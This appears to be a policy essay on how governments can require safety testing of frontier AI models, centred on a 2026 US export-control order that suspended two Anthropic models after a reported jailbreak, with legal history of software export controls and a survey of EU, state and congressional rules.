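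This argument is strong, and the record of 2025 supports it, but it is mainly an argument against having testers also enforce the law. A law could guarantee testers access to every sufficiently capable model and leave companies free to offer more. The deepest cooperation so far has also been on jailbreaks and software flaws, where the developer and the government wanted nearly the same thing, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if a tester recommended a long and expensive delay.

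Suppose that a delay would cost the developer C in lost profit and would prevent expected harm of E, and that the developer would itself bear a share s of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. If it considers only its own finances, it will delay when

s × E > C

Leaving aside what users lose by waiting, the public would want a delay whenever the expected harm it prevents exceeds the earnings the developer loses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model earns $20 million a day, that a delay would prevent $2 billion of expected harm, and that the developer would bear 10 per cent of that harm. The developer would save $200 million by delaying, so it would accept a one-day delay costing $20 million but not a 30-day delay costing $600 million, even though the 30-day delay would leave the public far better off. The developer would have to bear more than 30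 per cent of the harm before a 30-day delay was in its own interest.

The calculation fits the many quick repairs and the lack of published examples of postponed launches, but it leaves out conscience and reputation, which sometimes matter a great deal. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview off the market in April, although it could have sold it widely and no government had ordered it to hold back. Companies can show restraint when the stakes are high, but Anthropic had decided for itself that the danger was real. Cooperation is more fragile when the developer and the government disagree about the danger.

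Anthropic and the White House disagreed in June, after Amazon researchers got past some of Fable 5's filters. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said that Anthropic had put "the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in three phone calls that the bypass was not the kind of jailbreak they feared. Anthropic may have been right about the technical question, but it was also selling the product, and the government had no independent verdict that both sides had agreed in advance to accept.

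Amodei does not think voluntary testing is enough. Two days before the Commerce Department's order, he called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" covering cyber security, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research (Hendrix, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*). A mandatory test would also bind his competitors. That may serve his own interests, but it is also a good reason for having one, because a developer that accepts a costly delay needs to know that its competitors will face the same test.

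## What governments can do when cooperation fails

On 12 June 2026, the US commerce secretary used export controls to impose a licence requirement on two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing of AI models. Anthropic responded to the requirement by switching off both models for every customer in the world. A government can evidently stop access to a model over its developer's objections even without a law on AI, though no court has decided whether officials were entitled to use export controls this way.

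### The Fable 5 order

Officials had begun to lose trust in Anthropic before Fable 5 went on sale. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace part of this distrust to the list of organisations with access to Mythos. The government approved the 111 names Anthropic submitted, and Anthropic then said it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic said the company cut the firm off quickly when officials asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

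Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past some of the model's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call about something else with White House officials, who referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

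Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that the administration had spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5.21 p.m. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had taken both models offline for everyone by about 10 p.m.

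The order also cut off customers in allied countries without notice. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of trusted partners and their foreign employees. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the list covered more than a hundred companies and some government agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, the company promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report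 malicious activity. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (techpartner.news) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the requirement "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The administration argued that Anthropic had left a dangerous product on the market. The White House's David Sacks said the bypass could turn Fable 5 into a cyber weapon. He said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), another official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and had released the model anyway. Nolan relays a Semafor report that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though Semafor could not establish what evidence they had.

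Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release and then recalled the model over a trivial finding. A source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would, if the same standard applied to everyone, "essentially halt all new model deployments". Fable 5 had shown Amazon's researchers how to exploit one software flaw, but Anthropic later reported that all eight other models it tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also said that staff at CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, tested both the original and repaired safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

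The public evidence on the technical question favours Anthropic. The company ran those tests itself, but it named the models, while the administration published nothing to support its view. However, the jailbreak of Fable 5's filters does not explain why the order also restricted Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied to vetted partners without the cyber safeguards. The suspicions about Chinese access explain that restriction better. The government may have had a reasonable worry about who was getting Mythos 5 and made its case mainly with a weaker argument about Fable 5.

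The two sides had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and how easily people can find it. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure. A shared scale would have given officials a firmer basis for acting than a phone call from a chief executive, though it would not have settled the argument about China.

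### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need a licence to leave the United States. It normally does this by publishing a rule, but it can also send one company an "is informed" letter, as Lutnick did, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and confidentially. The regulations treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country. This is called a deemed export, and it is why the order covered people inside the United States.

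Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the second lets it require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the public evidence about the models gives some support to the concern about military-intelligence users, but there is no precedent for using the second provision to restrict every foreigner in every country.

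The larger doubt is whether answering a user's question through a hosted model counts as an export at all, since the model's parameters stay on the developer's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that these opinions are still on the BIS website. In January, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under the export rules. The bill would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power.

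The government could reply that access lets a competitor distil the model, which is nearly as good as taking it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers by comparing the model to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the source code from the object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot one.

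The government could better argue that the regulations cover the model's answers. They apply to information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include working attack code. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers this arguable and calls the legal framework "facially plausible". This argument also fits the danger better, because the harm would come from particular answers. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models and did not mention their answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use this way, the government would have to show that the filters were failing, which was the point in dispute.

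No court ruled on these questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned. A future challenge would also be difficult, because the export-control statute exempts the department's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". He is probably right, but a company that has a few hours to decide and could face criminal penalties will usually obey an order even if its legal basis is weak.

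A nationality rule also affects many companies besides the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build models into their own tools, some of which switch to the newest version automatically. An American firm with one Canadian engineer would need to know which of its programs send requests to the restricted model and whether that engineer can use them, even indirectly.

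### What happened with earlier controls on software

In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote of Anthropic that a government will eventually believe a company that describes its "product as a munition in every press release." Girnus added that earlier limits on software exports, such as the encryption rules of the 1990s, had generally failed.

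Until 1996, the US government's list of munitions included most software that could keep information secret, with exceptions for some weak products. The definition was based on what the software did, so it did not distinguish a spy's cipher from a shop's payment page. Companies could export ordinary products only with short keys, typically 40 bits, so Netscape made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995, the French researcher Damien Doligez used spare computers to try them and broke a message from the weak version in eight days.

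The rules caught people who had no wish to help a foreign army. Prosecutors investigated Phil Zimmermann for about three years after his free encryption program, PGP, spread abroad, then dropped the case. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, had to sue for the right to publish a cipher he had written. Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption without restriction. The government moved most encryption to the Commerce Department's civilian list in 1996 and allowed exports of most retail products from 2000, after a technical review. In 2015, long after these changes, researchers found that attackers could trick many websites into using the old, weaker export-grade keys because the sites still supported them.

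The Wassenaar Arrangement made a more careful attempt in 2013. Its members wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and to extract data or change how a program runs. They controlled the products used to create, deliver and operate intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

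Security researchers do much the same things when they test a network. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the controls in 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to tell a colleague abroad about a newly found flaw. HP withdrew its sponsorship of a hacking contest in Tokyo that year because of the legal uncertainty. In contrast, Italy gave Hacking Team, one of the spyware companies that had prompted the controls, a general export licence and did not revoke it until 2016. The Commerce Department withdrew its proposal, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted disclosing flaws and responding to cyber incidents. American rules with a broad exception for defensive work took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement.

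Commerce went to the other extreme in January 2020 with a narrow control on AI software for analysing satellite and aerial imagery. Exports to every country except Canada needed a licence. The control applied only to software specially designed to train a particular type of neural network, and a product was not covered unless it had all four listed features, including a graphical interface for picking out examples of an object. This definition probably caught few people by mistake, but it probably also missed most of the software that worried officials, since a developer could avoid the control by leaving out the interface.

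Commerce put the imagery software in a temporary category for items it has not yet classified permanently. Mayer Brown suggests using the same category for AI models once officials have settled on technical criteria. That would be better than secret letters because every developer could read the criteria. But the criteria would need frequent revision, and the imagery rule shows how easily a precise technical description can miss the danger.

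The model-weights rule of January 2025 controlled the parameters of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose parameters anyone could already download, and the threshold was meant to rise as those models improved. Legally, this was by far the clearest of the definitions, because sending a file of parameters across a border is clearly an export. The rule would still have burdened developers that wanted to run their models in foreign data centres. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, just before companies had to comply. A rule of this kind would not stop an attacker from using a model through its website.

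Lutnick's letter avoided the problem of definition by naming two products, so security researchers did not have to wonder whether their home-made tools were covered. But the order cut off every customer of both products and gave other developers no rule to follow. According to Nolan, an official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would need to go through the government before release, but did not say how developers could tell whether a model was that capable.

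### What standing laws can reach

The European Union has the strongest standing powers. Its AI Act has imposed duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model on the EU market. These powers extend to cyber offence and harmful manipulation because the code of practice lists both among the risks developers must assess.

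These powers do not amount to a licensing system, because a developer can launch a model without the Commission's approval. The Commission will usually learn what a model can do from the developer's own report, and it could act before a launch only if it already had cause for concern. It also can do little about a model that a company keeps off the European market, even though an attacker elsewhere could use it against a European hospital.

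American state laws mostly require developers to publish and report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about serious incidents, normally within 15 days. The law covers models that give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For cyber attacks, it covers a model that carries one out without meaningful human oversight, but does not clearly cover one that helps a human hacker.

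New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and now resembles the Californian law, but gives developers only 72 hours to report incidents. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers dropped that clause after negotiations with the governor. In 2024, California's governor vetoed a stricter bill that would also have barred some releases.

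| | Duty before release | Largest fine | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Assess and reduce serious risks, including cyber offence | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Yes, within the EU market |
| California | Publish a framework and a report on the model | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York (from January 2027) | Publish a framework and a report on the model | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No |

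For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum European fine would be €600 million. A developer making $20 million a day from a model would earn back California's $1 million fine in 72 minutes. Fines of that size may still influence a company that cares about its reputation, but they would not make a long delay worthwhile for a company that doesn't.

Under the Californian law, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework, so its voluntary promises are legally binding while the framework is in force. The developer can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

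Illinois relies on audits. An outside auditor can discover that a company did not run the tests it described, which officials reading the company's report would probably miss. Timing matters most for screening. An audit that must finish before launch can screen the model, whereas a yearly audit would cover several models that customers were already using. If the auditor checks a developer only against its own framework, a company whose framework has no cyber threshold can still pass.

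Outside the European Union, none of these laws clearly gives officials the power to hold back a model because of what it can do. The state laws still make voluntary testing more useful, because they create a public record that testers can compare with their findings.

### Proposals for mandatory testing

Several proposals in Congress would go further. In September, Senate negotiators were discussing requiring developers to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The commerce secretary would be able to ask a developer for proof and send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also considering giving federal courts a role when the government wants to block a release, and barring states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

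A coalition that includes Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September to ask for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to add their own rules. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published the letter. The coalition's objection to replacing state laws makes sense if the federal duty is only to be "reasonable", a word that Reuters could not get anyone to define.

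Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published the most detailed outline on 7 October. Under it, NIST would write standards for models capable of causing catastrophic harm, including through cyber attacks, chemical and biological threats, and agents that escape from test environments. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that government and independent experts would test models continuously, and that auditors would confirm that a developer met the standards before it released a covered model. Developers would have to give testers the access they needed.

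Cantwell also wrote to the White House that month with Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of the Senate's subcommittee on military cyber security. They urged the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety and to the cyber threats from AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. The letter is not binding, but it suggests that the two parties can agree more easily on cyber capability than on other parts of the subject.

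Delay is the most common objection to mandatory testing. CEPA, a policy institute, argues that the June order hurt the people who defend networks, and a slow compulsory review could hurt them again with every new model. A rule based on American merger law could limit the delay. Companies planning a large merger notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days. They may then go ahead unless officials ask for more information or persuade a judge to stop them. Under a similar rule for AI, developers could release a model if the government did not respond in time, and the government would have to prove its case to block one. Vetted defenders could use the model during the wait, so the delay would mostly affect customers who don't urgently need it. Judges would have to assess technical evidence quickly, but they already issue temporary orders within days when harm could be irreversible.

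Critics also fear that restrictions will drive customers to foreign suppliers. After the June order, the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", according to Lawfare. Five Democratic senators warned in August that a "black-box" process would encourage businesses to adopt Chinese open-weight models, as MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reported. But sudden, unexplained intervention is what put these customers off, and the senators concluded that Congress should pass a statute. A predictable test is much easier to plan around, though it would still leave American developers with costs that a foreign developer of open-weight models could escape.

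Secrecy is a harder problem, because unfixed flaws have to stay secret even when a developer disputes a result. The five senators asked the administration to explain its policy in an unclassified document, with a classified annex if necessary, and decisions under a testing law could follow the same format. The government would publish the threshold and its general reasons, and judges and lawyers with security clearance would see the rest. This would be slower than sending a confidential letter, but it would have required someone to explain in writing in June what was wrong with Fable 5.

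The free-speech objection goes back to the encryption cases. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that requiring Bernstein to get a licence before publishing his encryption code was an unlawful prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court could decide, so the precedent is weaker than people often assume. In 2000, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code.

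A law that required permission before a developer published a model's parameters would be much like the rules Bernstein challenged. A hosted model is more like a service, and a law that required testing whether the model could break into computers would regulate what it does more than what it expresses, so the law would have a fair chance in court. Courts would, and should, be much more skeptical of a law that held back a model for being too persuasive about politics.

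Senators left Washington for the pre-election recess without advancing a comprehensive AI package. President Trump had said in September that existing powers were adequate, which Reuters took as an indication that he would not sign new rules. Those powers include the export regulations, under which the Commerce Department can send another letter if another developer refuses a request that the White House considers urgent.
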